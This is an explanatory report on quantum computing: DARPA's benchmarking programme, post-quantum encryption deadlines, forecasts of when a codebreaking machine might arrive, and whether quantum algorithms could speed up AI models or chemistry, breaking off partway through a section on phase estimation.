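DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, runs a Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033. It defines this as a machine whose computational value exceeds its cost. Companies first submit a concept (Stage A, up to $1 million per company), then a detailed development plan (Stage B, up to $15 million). In Stage C (up to $300 million), government experts test whether each company's hardware works as designed.

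DARPA has become more optimistic about large quantum computers. Its *Stage B Selection* (2025) left open whether several companies, one or none would succeed in building one. In March 2026, DARPA estimated that at least one company was more likely than not to succeed by 2033, though it could not tell which (DARPA 2026). This estimate deserves more weight than a company's roadmap because DARPA sells no quantum computers and has examined more than 20 organisations. IonQ, for example, gave it data from prototypes.

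DARPA reasons that the companies face different obstacles, so one company's failure does not mean the others will fail. Six companies were in Stage C in October 2026: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum. If each had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.89^6, or about 50%. If a single shared obstacle could stop all six, the chance would be closer to 11%. The actual chance is probably in between, because the hardware differs but every design needs fast decoding and a supply of magic states.

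The stages do not rank the companies. Google was in Stage A, and Quantinuum and QuEra were in Stage B, although Google and Quantinuum have published some of the strongest error-correction results. DARPA's target also differs from building a codebreaking machine, because a company could meet it by running one valuable simulation at a profit.

Governments have set dates for replacing encryption that a quantum computer could break. A White House order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to use new methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* explains that the order's definition of high-value systems excludes national security systems. Under separate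 rules, new commercial national security systems must support the new encryption from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must phase out older ones that can't run it, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish the switch by the end of 2030, and Canada wants its high-priority federal systems to do so by the end of 2031.

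Governments have reason to set these deadlines earlier than they expect a codebreaking machine, so the deadlines are not forecasts that one will exist in 2030. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) explains that foreign actors may already be collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Michele Mosca, a co-founder of the security company evolutionQ, turned this concern into a rule. An organisation is too late if the years its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to change its encryption, exceed the years until a codebreaking machine arrives. For example, a file encrypted the old way at the end of 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if no such machine exists before the end of 2040. So a government that expects the machine in 2040 still has reason to finish by 2030. Recorded signatures matter less,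 because a forger needs the quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures. This may be why the deadline for signatures is a year later.

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency expects a codebreaking quantum computer within 15 years, or possibly 10 if newer error-correcting codes work, according to Ivezic's commentary *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in October 2026 that most industry experts expect one, possibly as early as the 2030s. It also found that none of the 24 agencies it reviewed was fully prepared.

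### What experts expect

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk, has published an expert survey every year since 2019. For the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that someone would build, within various periods, a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in 24 hours. The experts chose from a set of probability ranges. Based on the counts that Ivezic reports, their answers for the next 10 years were as follows.

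| Chance within 10 years | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 7 |
| 5% to 30% | 6 |
| 30% to 70% | 7 |
| 70% to 95% | 4 |
| 95% to 99% | 1 |
| Above 99% | 1 |

Averaging the lower ends of these ranges gives about 28%, and averaging the upper ends gives about 49%. Mosca and Piani call these two headline figures the pessimistic and optimistic interpretations of the survey. For 15 years, the figures are 51% and 70%. The averages don't show how divided the experts were. Seven thought a codebreaking machine within 10 years was very unlikely, and six thought it was at least likely.

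The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* gives the optimistic 10-year figure as 27% for 2022 and 31% for 2023. It rose to 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Experts cited Google's Willow chip and Gidney's lower estimate for breaking RSA-2048 as reasons for their optimism. However, the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than those of 2022 and 2023.

Ivezic, who runs a consultancy on quantum security, doubts that the latest jump means much. The sample shrank from 37 experts in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and then 26, and he argues that the averages could move noticeably if two or three people changed their answers. But moving one expert from the 5–30% range to the 30–70% range raises the optimistic average by only 1.5 percentage points, so about ten would have to move to raise it by 15. The smaller sample can't explain the whole rise either. If the six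 most sceptical experts had dropped out after 2024 and nobody else had changed their answer, the average would have risen from 34% to only about 42%, so some experts probably did become more optimistic.

Other weaknesses of the survey are harder to dismiss. None of the respondents was based in China, and few worked at the companies building fault-tolerant machines. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ, which runs the survey, sells products that protect against quantum attacks. The experts also answered before the Pinnacle design and the two elliptic-curve studies of March 2026 appeared, so they might give higher chances today.

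Shaw argues in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that the usual focus on RSA-2048 is misguided because 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption will probably become vulnerable much earlier. If he is right, the survey's estimates for RSA-2048 understate the chance of a machine that can break at least one of the two.

### How the "Quantum Horizon" simulation works

Gershteyn and Alber combined hardware trends with expert opinion in June 2026 to forecast when a quantum computer will be able to break the elliptic-curve signatures of Bitcoin and Ethereum. Both of them have held cryptocurrencies. They ran a simulation many times, drawing random values from fixed ranges, and each run of the hardware model follows the same steps:

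1. Start with the best machine of 2026, which has about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and double that number every 1.0 to 2.5 years.
2. Take an estimate of the physical qubits needed to break a key, and halve it every 4 to 20 years as algorithms and error correction improve. The estimates they cite range from 500,000 to 320 million.
3. Find the year in which the machine becomes large enough.
4. Add a readiness lag of 2 to 12 years, because having enough qubits is not the same as having a working fault-tolerant computer.

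They then mixed the resulting dates with dates from expert surveys, giving each half of the weight.

The effect of the ranges is easiest to see with fixed values. If the machine needs to grow by a factor F, it has to close a gap of log₂(F) doublings. With d years per hardware doubling and h years per halving of the requirement,

years until arrival = log₂(F) / (1/d + 1/h) + lag.

The table applies this formula to a machine with 1,200 qubits in mid-2026. The fast case uses the most favourable end of every range (d = 1, h = 4, lag = 2), the middle case uses the midpoints (d = 1.75, h = 12, lag = 7), and the slow case uses the least favourable ends (d = 2.5, h = 20, lag = 12).

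| Physical qubits needed today | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2035 | 2046 | 2057 |
| 10 million | 2038 | 2053 | 2067 |
| 320 million | 2042 | 2060 | 2078 |

In Gershteyn and Alber's simulation, the hardware model's dates centre on about 2052, close to the middle case for 10 million qubits, while the survey dates centre on 2038 to 2040. Mixing the two produces a distribution with two peaks more than a decade apart. Its median is about 2046, which is not an especially likely year under either the surveys or the hardware model. Gershteyn and Alber therefore advise against using the median and give cumulative probabilities instead: about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

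The choice of equal weights has a large effect on the 2035 figure.

| Weight on surveys | Chance by 2035 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 2050 |
| 50% | about 16% | 2046 |
| 75% | 24% | 2041 |

We can work out each source's contribution from these figures. Let S be the chance of a codebreaking machine by 2035 according to the surveys, and H the chance according to the hardware model. Then 0.25S + 0.75H = 8% and 0.75S + 0.25H = 24%, so S = 32% and H = 0. The hardware model's estimate of almost no chance fits the table of dates, where even the fastest case only just produces such a machine by 2035. The one-in-six figure is half of the surveys' 32%.

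Gershteyn and Alber acknowledge that they had no principled reason for using equal weights and that the 2035 figure depends on this choice. Their near-term forecast therefore does not independently support the surveys. The hardware model matters more for the later dates.

### Do its assumptions fit recent results?

A halving time of 4 to 20 years looks too long for the number of physical qubits needed. The estimate for breaking RSA-2048 fell about twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, halving about every 1.4 years. If that rate continued, the middle-case date for a requirement of 500,000 qubits would move from 2046 to 2040.

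The faster rate is the relevant one because the simulation compares numbers of physical qubits. The slow range fits better if we count qubit-hours, which slightly more than halved between the 2019 design and Pinnacle in 2026, a halving time of about six years. The number of logical qubits needed for elliptic curves has also fallen slowly, from 2,330 in 2017 to 1,200 in 2026, or about one halving in nine years.

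That rate can't last indefinitely. The neutral-atom design by Cain and colleagues already uses only about eight atoms per logical qubit, so better encoding could halve its size at most three more times. A slow decline would be a reasonable assumption for a forecast that started from this design. Gershteyn and Alber started from at least 500,000 qubits and left out the design, which had appeared more than two months before their study.

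With a requirement of 10,000 atoms and all other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives 2030 in the fast case, 2038 in the middle case and 2045 in the slow case. The middle case then falls in the same years as the survey estimates, so the two peaks would largely merge. The 2038 date is still uncertain, because the design relies on codes and atom movements that nobody has demonstrated at that scale. But the later peak seems to come mostly from older, larger estimates of what a codebreaking machine needs.

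Hardware may instead grow more slowly than assumed. The two largest machines that Gershteyn and Alber list, from IBM and Atom Computing, date from late 2023, and they list nothing larger from the following two and a half years. IBM plans a linked system for 2027 with 1,040 programmable qubits, fewer than the 1,121 on its 2023 chip. Companies have spent those years making qubits more accurate, which reduces the number needed but does not raise the qubit count. Laboratories have also trapped several thousand atoms, though not in a working computer.

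The readiness lag is the least certain input, because nobody has built a large fault-tolerant machine. Gershteyn and Alber call it a modelling assumption, not a measurement. It may matter most for designs with about 10,000 atoms, where it accounts for 7 years of the 12-year wait in the middle case.

### Why "Brace for impact" gives earlier dates

Dallaire-Demers and colleagues give 2027 to 2033 as the first plausible window for a codebreaking quantum computer. They plotted published estimates of the qubits needed on the same chart as companies' roadmaps and looked for the years when the two meet. The earliest meeting points are in the late 2020s and the more conservative ones in the early 2030s. They describe the chart as an overlay of the two trends, not a prediction, and attach no probability to the window.

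Most of the difference from Gershteyn and Alber comes from the assumed rate of hardware growth. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues accept the roadmaps as stated, and IonQ's projected doubling every four months is three times as fast as the most optimistic rate in the simulation. They also include smaller designs, such as their own estimate of 38,581 cat qubits, which assumes better hardware than exists today. Cat qubits are superconducting qubits that suppress one of the two basic types of error by themselves.

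The other main difference is that Gershteyn and Alber's simulation includes a lag, while the chart treats a codebreaking machine as plausible as soon as a company has enough qubits. Without the lag, the simulation's fast case for 500,000 qubits moves from 2035 to 2033, the last year of the chart's window. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues name conditions that could push the window later, including the supply of magic states, the code distance needed for runs of several hours, and classical electronics that can keep up with the error correction. Gershteyn and Alber's lag stands in for delays of this kind.

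The early end of the window looks unrealistic. A codebreaking machine in 2027 would need at least 10,000 physical qubits working together with error correction, but IBM plans to have about a thousand that year, and Helios, the machine with the best error correction, has 98. A date close to 2033 is more plausible, but it would require either a company that meets an unusually ambitious roadmap or a neutral-atom machine that needs only a few years of engineering once it has enough atoms.

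## Could a quantum computer train or run AI models faster?

Nobody has found a quantum algorithm that would train or run a large language model faster from start to finish. Quantum computers can do some matrix calculations in exponentially fewer steps, but only if the data is quick to load, the matrix has suitable properties and the user needs just a summary of the answer. The arithmetic in large models fits those conditions poorly. In April 2026 researchers proved that a small quantum computer can do the work of an enormous classical memory for some older machine-learning methods. That saves memory, but it doesn't make the calculation faster than on a classical computer with enough memory.

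### The arithmetic inside a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It represents each token as a list of numbers and repeatedly multiplies that list by matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Meta's widely used Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and about 8 billion weights. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 16 billion operations. Between the multiplications, the model applies simple nonlinear functions and compares tokens with one another.

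During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with the actual text. It then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly. For each weight and token, going forwards takes about two operations and going backwards about four, so training takes about six. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7 × 10^23 operations.

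Most of the matrices are dense, meaning that few of their entries are zero. AI chips can do many multiplications in parallel, so they handle dense matrices well. A fault-tolerant quantum computer's operations are slow, so it can't compete by doing the same multiplications one at a time. It needs an algorithm that avoids most of them.

| Step | Closest quantum method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
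| Read the training text | quantum oracle sketching | the machine still has to take in the samples one by one |
| Multiply a list by a weight matrix | hold the list in amplitudes and apply the matrix as a quantum operation | loading the weights and reading out the result |
| Apply a nonlinear function | approximate it with extra operations | quantum gates are linear, so each approximation adds work |
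| Find the gradient | estimate it from repeated measurements | billions of separate numbers to find |
| Adjust the weights | none that helps | one simple addition per weight |
| Pick the best of many candidate answers | Grover's search | the speedup is only quadratic |

### The HHL algorithm and its conditions

Many machine-learning methods solve a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the unknown list. Fitting a straight line to data is a simple case. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for such systems, usually called HHL after their initials. HHL stores numbers in the amplitudes of qubits, and 30 qubits can hold a billion of them. Under the right conditions, the number of steps grows with the number of qubits rather than the number of equations.

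HHL starts with b stored in the machine's amplitudes. If A is symmetric, it has directions, called eigenvectors, that it stretches or shrinks without turning. To solve the equations, the machine splits b into parts along these directions and divides each part by the factor by which A stretches it. It finds these factors by treating A as the energy of a quantum system and simulating how that system changes over time, which quantum computers do well.

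Suppose b has parts 0.8 and 0.6 along two directions, with stretching factors of 1 and 0.5. Dividing each part by its factor gives a solution with parts 0.8 and 1.2. Squared amplitudes can't add up to more than 1, so the machine first produces a version half that size, with parts 0.4 and 0.6. It marks this version with an extra qubit and measures that qubit. The chance of success is 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, and after a failure the machine starts again.

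The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest. When κ is large, the machine has to shrink the solution much further, and the chance of success can fall to about 1/κ². Later versions of the algorithm need a number of steps roughly proportional to κ, so if κ is a million, the calculation is long even with few qubits.

Loading the data and reading out the answer limit the speedup too. If b is a billion unrelated numbers, putting them into the amplitudes takes about a billion operations, which cancels the exponential speedup. Each measurement of the solution x returns only one position in the list, so recovering all of x would take billions of runs. HHL therefore suits questions with short answers, such as the total heat a large electrical network gives off.

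One proposed solution to the loading problem is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored values in superposition. But Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that the classical processors needed to keep QRAM working could often solve the original problem directly.

Researchers at Google have become cautious about such speedups. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) write in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* that the practical advantage of an exponential speedup in linear algebra frequently shrinks once all the required computing resources are counted, though people often assume such a speedup must help machine learning. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025) find in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* that commercial problems rarely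 meet the requirements for data structure, sparsity and condition number. The newsletter article *Quantum advantage on classical data* quotes the same Google group as saying it knows of no paper that identifies a promising real-world use of HHL with a better-than-quadratic speedup, although more than 4,000 papers cite the algorithm.

Language models are a poor match even in principle. Ordinary training doesn't solve linear equations. Some alternative methods do, but they use a matrix that describes how the error's slope changes with the weights, and for neural networks this matrix usually has a very large condition number. The solution also contains one adjustment for each of the 8 billion weights, and training requires all of them.

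Dense matrices are a further problem for HHL. In 2018 Leonard Wossnig, Zhikuan Zhao and Anupam Prakash published a version that handles them, but its running time grows as the square root of the matrix's width instead of its logarithm, even when the data is already in a quantum memory.

Two proposals from 2024 come closer to real AI workloads. Junyu Liu and colleagues found that a quantum computer could train a network for T rounds in a number of steps that grows with T² but only with the logarithm of the number of weights. For this to work, the network has to be sparse, and small disturbances during training have to die out. They examined networks of 7 million to 103 million weights and saw a possible benefit early in training, after removing most of the weights.

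Naixu Guo and colleagues designed quantum versions of the main parts of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their method assumes that the machine can already access the weights in quantum form, and it leaves the output in the amplitudes of a quantum state. Both proposals are serious attempts at an exponential speedup, but neither shows one for a dense language model when the time for loading and readout is included.

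### How Tang matched a quantum algorithm

A solution to the loading problem may help classical computers just as much as quantum ones. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, using a huge table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. They assumed that customers' tastes follow a small number of patterns, which makes the table approximately low-rank. The algorithm's running time grew only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size, which was exponentially better than any classical method known at the time. Readout wasn't a problem because the algorithm only had to output one good recommendation.

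The algorithm relied on a tree-shaped data structure that lets a quantum computer prepare its states quickly. In 2018 Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old undergraduate at the University of Texas, found a classical algorithm that could do as well while trying to prove that none existed.

Each leaf of the tree stores the square of one number, and each branching point stores the sum of the leaves below it. For the list 3, 4, the leaves hold 9 and 16 and the top holds 25. A classical computer can start at the top and choose branches at random in proportion to these sums, which picks the first entry with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5 gives the same probabilities. For a billion entries, reaching a leaf takes about 30 steps.

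Tang's algorithm uses such random picks to select a few rows and columns. In a low-rank table, this sample contains nearly all the information about the main patterns, so the computer can find them there and use them to choose a recommendation. Its running time also grows only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size. The quantum algorithm may still be faster, but by a polynomial factor instead of an exponential one.

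Tang's *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (2019) discusses how to compare quantum and classical machine-learning algorithms fairly. Many of the quantum algorithms take quantum states as input, while classical algorithms take ordinary data. The quantum algorithm may be no faster overall if preparing those states takes too long. When a data structure speeds up the preparation, the classical algorithm should be allowed to use that structure too.

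Tang and others soon found similar classical methods for principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a data set, and for low-rank linear equations. Researchers call this dequantisation. In 2019, Juan Miguel Arrazola and colleagues tested these methods and found that they worked better than the theoretical bounds suggested, but only on very large matrices with a low rank and a low condition number.

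The HHL algorithm still offers a speedup over classical methods for sparse, high-rank matrices. A classical method that efficiently handled every such case could also run Shor's algorithm, as could one that efficiently simulated every quantum system. Language models benefit little from this speedup because their weight matrices are dense.

### Quantum oracle sketching

Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google, MIT and the start-up Oratomic developed quantum oracle sketching, a way to load data without storing it. The method takes in random samples one at a time and discards each after use.

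In the simplest version, the data is a long list of yes-or-no values, and each sample reveals one of them. To use this data, a quantum algorithm needs an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude for every "yes" entry, as in Grover's search. The machine builds that operation gradually, by rotating the amplitude for an entry by a small angle each time a sample shows that the entry is a "yes".

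With four entries and 400 samples, each "yes" sample turns the amplitude of its entry by 1.8 degrees. Each entry comes up about 100 times, so the total turn for a "yes" entry is about 180 degrees, which is a sign flip. If that entry comes up only 95 times, its amplitude turns by 171 degrees, and the sign flip is slightly wrong.

In oracle sketching, each sample affects only one entry's amplitude, so these random errors don't compound across entries. M samples of a list with N entries leave a total error of about N/M. With general random rotations, the error would be about N²/M, and the machine would need more than N² samples to look at the data once, which could have made the method useless.

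An algorithm that queries the data Q times needs fresh samples for each query. Each query must also be Q times more accurate to keep the total error below a limit ε, so a dataset of N entries requires about NQ²/ε samples. For a million entries, 100 queries and a 10% error limit, that is about 10^11 samples, or 100,000 per entry, ignoring constant factors. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better.

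They also deal with readout by measuring the final state repeatedly to produce a small classical model, which can label any number of new items on an ordinary computer.

### What the theorems say about memory and time

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to linear equations, to sorting items into two classes and to principal component analysis. For linear equations with N unknowns, the number of qubits needed grows only as a power of log N, and the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to N. A classical computer given the same number of samples fails if its memory is smaller than about N^0.99. If the data also keeps changing while the underlying answer stays nearly the same, a classical computer with too little memory needs more samples than any polynomial in N.

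The proof uses problems in which each useful fact is spread over a block of N noisy samples. The computer has to remember something from one block to make sense of the next. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most S bits across each boundary, so after M samples it has carried about S × M/N bits. If the task requires C bits of information, then

M × S must be at least about N × C.

The quantum computer needs about NQ² samples. If the classical computer gets the same number, its memory S must be at least about C/Q². For a version of the Forrelation problem, Q is a small constant and C is almost as large as N, so the classical memory must be nearly as large as the data.

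This argument doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computing, so nobody can dequantise the theorem as Tang did with the recommendation algorithm. It would hold even if quantum computers turned out to be no faster than classical ones. The problems in the proof are artificial, though Zhao and colleagues argue that a classical method that works on all suitable data must also handle them. But a company only needs a method that works on its own data, which may be much easier.

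The advantage also disappears if the classical computer has enough memory to store the data. It can then finish in a comparable number of steps, and Zhao and colleagues accept that it may be faster in practice because its operations are faster. This memory is cheap, since a trillion numbers take up about 4 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. A superconducting quantum computer would need 5.4 years to take in a trillion samples at one Toffoli gate each, and picking out one of a trillion entries takes dozens of these gates. Running many updates in parallel might shorten this considerably, because their order doesn't matter, but nobody has yet worked out the full running time.

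The best case for oracle sketching is therefore data that arrives too fast to store. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which generates petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. But the quantum computer would have to process the data as fast as it arrives. One petabyte an hour is about 280 gigabytes a second, while a superconducting machine that runs Toffoli gates one after another can do about 6,000 gates a second.

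### Tests on real data, and the responses

Zhao and colleagues compared the memory that quantum and classical methods need for four data sets: film reviews, gene activity in single blood cells, newsgroup posts and chemical compounds. For the film reviews and blood cells, they report that a quantum computer could use fewer than 60 logical qubits, while classical methods would have to store about a million times as many numbers if they keep the whole data set, or about 10,000 times as many if they process the data as a stream.

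The number of qubits grows slowly because it depends on logarithms. By the paper's formula for classification, a data set with a million items, a million features and at most 1,000 non-zero entries in any row or column needs 58 logical qubits. A streaming method has to store about a million numbers, but these take up only 4 megabytes, less than many photographs, while 58 logical qubits may take thousands of physical ones. At this size the quantum computer has no practical use, so the tests matter mainly as evidence of how memory requirements grow.

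Zhao and colleagues calculated the exact solution directly, because the quantum method provably approaches it given enough samples. They did not use a quantum computer or simulate the full quantum circuits on a classical one. They gave every method as many samples and as much time as it needed, so the results don't measure speed. More sophisticated streaming methods gained up to 7 percentage points of accuracy at medium memory sizes but only 0.2 points at the largest. Methods designed for one data set might do better, but Zhao and colleagues left those for later work.

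*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) examined what it would take to run the method. Markidis made 32 artificial DNA sequences, eight variants of each of four parents, and tested whether sampled data was enough to match a sequence to another from the same parent. With 8,192 samples, about half the number of overlapping four-letter strings in the data, 99% of the matches were correct. This supports the claim that a rough version of the data can be good enough.

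But the circuits were far too long for current hardware. A smaller test with nine qubits and 1,024 samples needed about 398,000 two-qubit gates, even after Markidis merged repeated updates, while IBM's Nighthawk r2 supports about 7,500 operations. He also prepared the circuits in advance on a classical computer because most current machines can't accept new data during a run. Preparing them this way gives up the proven memory advantage.

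Rambler's *Доказаны преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ* reports that Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University sees a possible use at the Large Hadron Collider but warns that many AI tasks could not move from data centres to quantum computers. In the same article, Hsin-Yuan Huang, a co-author of the study and Oratomic's chief technology officer, considers a machine with 60 logical qubits realistic by the end of the decade. Zhao claims that 300 logical qubits could beat a classical computer made from every atom in the observable universe, but adds that the data set and the processing time would have to be on the same scale.

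None of this applies to training large language models. Zhao writes on Quantum Frontiers that the results do not yet imply immediate usefulness for them. The theorems cover linear methods, and language models are nonlinear. Training also already processes text in batches, so it doesn't need the whole data set in fast memory. The weights, gradients and intermediate results fill that memory.

A small quantum memory can't simply replace the weights either. Measuring n qubits yields at most n bits, and Ashwin Nayak showed in 1999 that nearly the same limit applies even if the user wants to read only one bit of their choice. Oracle sketching fits within these limits because it extracts a narrow kind of answer, such as whether a review is positive, but a language model has to answer questions about millions of unrelated facts.

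### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

Another approach trains a quantum circuit instead of a classical network. The circuit, called a quantum neural network, has gates with adjustable angles that serve as its weights. The operator runs the circuit, measures the result, and changes the angles to improve it.

Finding the gradient of a quantum circuit takes much more computation than finding that of an ordinary network. For common types of gate, the operator gets the gradient for one angle by running the circuit with that angle increased by 90 degrees and again with it reduced by 90 degrees, then halving the difference between the average results. With 8 billion angles, one update would take 16 billion versions of the circuit, each run many times. For an ordinary network with 8 billion weights, a classical computer gets all the gradients from one backward pass.

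The gradient may also be too small to measure. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in deep circuits with random angles, gradients typically shrink exponentially with the number of qubits. Changing the angles then has almost no effect on the error, and researchers call this flat region a barren plateau. If the typical gradient for n qubits is 2^(−n/2), detecting it above the random variation in the measurements takes about 2^n runs. At a million runs a second, measuring the gradient for one angle in a 50-qubit circuit would take about 36 years.

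A simple circuit shows the same effect. Suppose each of 50 qubits starts at 0, a gate rotates each one by its own angle, and the score is the probability that all 50 measurements give 0. With random angles, each qubit gives 0 half the time on average, so the average score is 1 in 2^50, and changing one angle hardly affects the score. If the score is instead the average share of qubits that give 0, every angle has a measurable effect and training works. But each qubit then contributes separately, so a classical computer can calculate the score from 50 cosines.

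Marco Cerezo, Martin Larocca and colleagues argued in 2023 that this trade-off is common. The known ways to guarantee that a circuit has no barren plateau tend to confine the calculation to a small part of the exponentially large space of possibilities. A classical computer can often keep track of that part, sometimes using initial measurements from a quantum computer. Most circuits that people can train would then not need a quantum computer.

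The argument rests on a pattern across known designs, not a general theorem. In 2024, Elies Gil-Fuster and colleagues replied with ways to build circuits that are both trainable and hard to imitate classically, though they didn't address whether such circuits are useful. A well-chosen starting point might also avoid the plateau in a circuit where random starting angles would fail.

Tomašev and colleagues cite a further counterexample from 2025, a quantum model that generates data, can be trained and is provably beyond classical computers. Zhao and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote that work, list it among speedups that often rely on highly contrived problems. So trainable circuits with a quantum advantage exist, but nobody has found one for text, images or other ordinary data. The prospects are better for data that comes directly from quantum systems. Quantum computers may also supply training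 data for classical models.

Zhao is more hopeful, and compares quantum AI today to machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on methods they could analyse because they lacked the computing power to experiment. Neural networks later worked far better than theory had predicted. Large fault-tolerant quantum computers might bring a similar surprise, but the analogy is no reason to expect one.

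### Quantum circuits inside Llama

In May 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing reported running part of a language model on a quantum computer. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small trainable component, called an adapter, to Llama 3.1 8B without changing the original weights.

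The adapter sits in front of one matrix in the seventh attention layer. It splits the 4,096 numbers for each token into 1,024 groups of four and rotates each group. Each rotation has six adjustable parameters, for a total of 6,144. Aizpurua and colleagues trained these parameters on classical computers. To run the adapter on IBM's 156-qubit machine, they encoded each group in the amplitudes of two qubits, applied the rotation and measured 8,192 times. The measurements give the size of each number but not its sign, so a classical computer gives each output the sign of the corresponding input.

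They used perplexity to measure the gain. A perplexity of 9 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as an even choice among nine words.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.877 | |
| With the two-qubit adapter | 8.752 | 1.4% |
| With one large rotation of all 4,096 numbers | 8.618 | 2.9% |
| With an unrestricted classical matrix | 8.585 | 3.3% |

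The classical matrix did better, but it has about 16.8 million parameters, some 2,730 times as many as the adapter. The adapter still achieved almost half the improvement, which is a respectable result for small rotations. But a classical computer can apply the same rotations exactly, so the result isn't evidence for quantum computing.

The perplexity of 8.752 comes from a classical calculation. Measuring perplexity over a large body of text was impractical on the quantum computer, so Aizpurua and colleagues simulated the effect of its noise, which raised the figure to 8.759. They used the real machine to produce complete answers to individual questions, including two that the original model had got wrong, but they chose those two as examples of success. On the whole MMLU test, a large set of exam-style questions, accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 69.3% for the original model.

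The quantum computer was also extremely slow. The 1,024 rotations for the first token took 3 minutes and 6 seconds, and one full sequence took about 4 hours and 24 minutes. The rotations amount to 16,384 multiplications, which a laptop doing a billion a second would finish in 16 microseconds, roughly ten million times faster. Aizpurua and colleagues say that classical computers can simulate these circuits, and they claim no computational advantage. They present the run as a demonstration that the hardware can execute the circuits.

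They argue that a future advantage could come from larger circuits. In tests on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights, perplexity improved as the rotations grew from two qubits to ten, but simulated hardware noise ruined the output with as few as three. An arbitrary rotation on ten qubits takes about 524,000 parameters to describe, while a circuit with 200 layers of gates has only about 2,000.

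But such a circuit can produce only a small fraction of all possible rotations. A classical computer can also store the same 2,000 parameters and simulate the circuit by tracking 1,024 amplitudes. Even all 4,096 numbers that Llama uses for a token would fit in 12 qubits, which a laptop can simulate easily. Tracking every amplitude becomes impractical at around 50 qubits, but an adapter of that size would need a model that represents each token with about 10^15 numbers.

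## Could a quantum computer speed up science and engineering?

Quantum computers could speed up some calculations in chemistry, materials science and physics, most plausibly simulations of how a quantum system changes over time. The case is weaker for finding a molecule's lowest energy, the most common task in quantum chemistry. In January 2026 chemists used classical computers to estimate this energy for the molecule long treated as the standard target for quantum computers. Even a huge speedup in simulation would shorten most drug and materials programmes only modestly, because testing and manufacture take most of the time.

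### Why some electrons are hard to simulate

Chemists describe a molecule by placing its electrons in orbitals, each of which holds up to two electrons of opposite spin. In most molecules, one arrangement of the electrons dominates and the others are small corrections. Classical methods such as coupled cluster, which adds corrections for two, three or more electrons moving together, are accurate for these molecules.

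Strongly correlated electrons have no single dominant arrangement. The simplest example is a hydrogen molecule whose atoms are far apart, each with one electron. A calculation that puts both electrons in the lowest orbital, which spreads over both atoms, gives a 50% chance of finding them on the same atom. The correct state combines this arrangement, in equal weight, with one that puts both electrons in the next orbital. Interference between the two cancels the outcomes in which the electrons share an atom.

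A classical computer can easily handle two arrangements, but the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of orbitals. In *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers*, Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues (2016) put the limit for exact classical calculations at 18 electrons in 18 orbitals, which have about 2.4 billion arrangements. Fifty-four electrons in 54 orbitals have about 4 × 10^30. A quantum computer can represent all of them with 108 qubits, two per orbital (one for each spin direction).

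### How phase estimation finds an energy

When a molecule is in a state with a definite energy, all its amplitudes turn together, like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to the energy. A measurement can't detect this turning directly, because the chance of each outcome depends only on the size of its amplitude.

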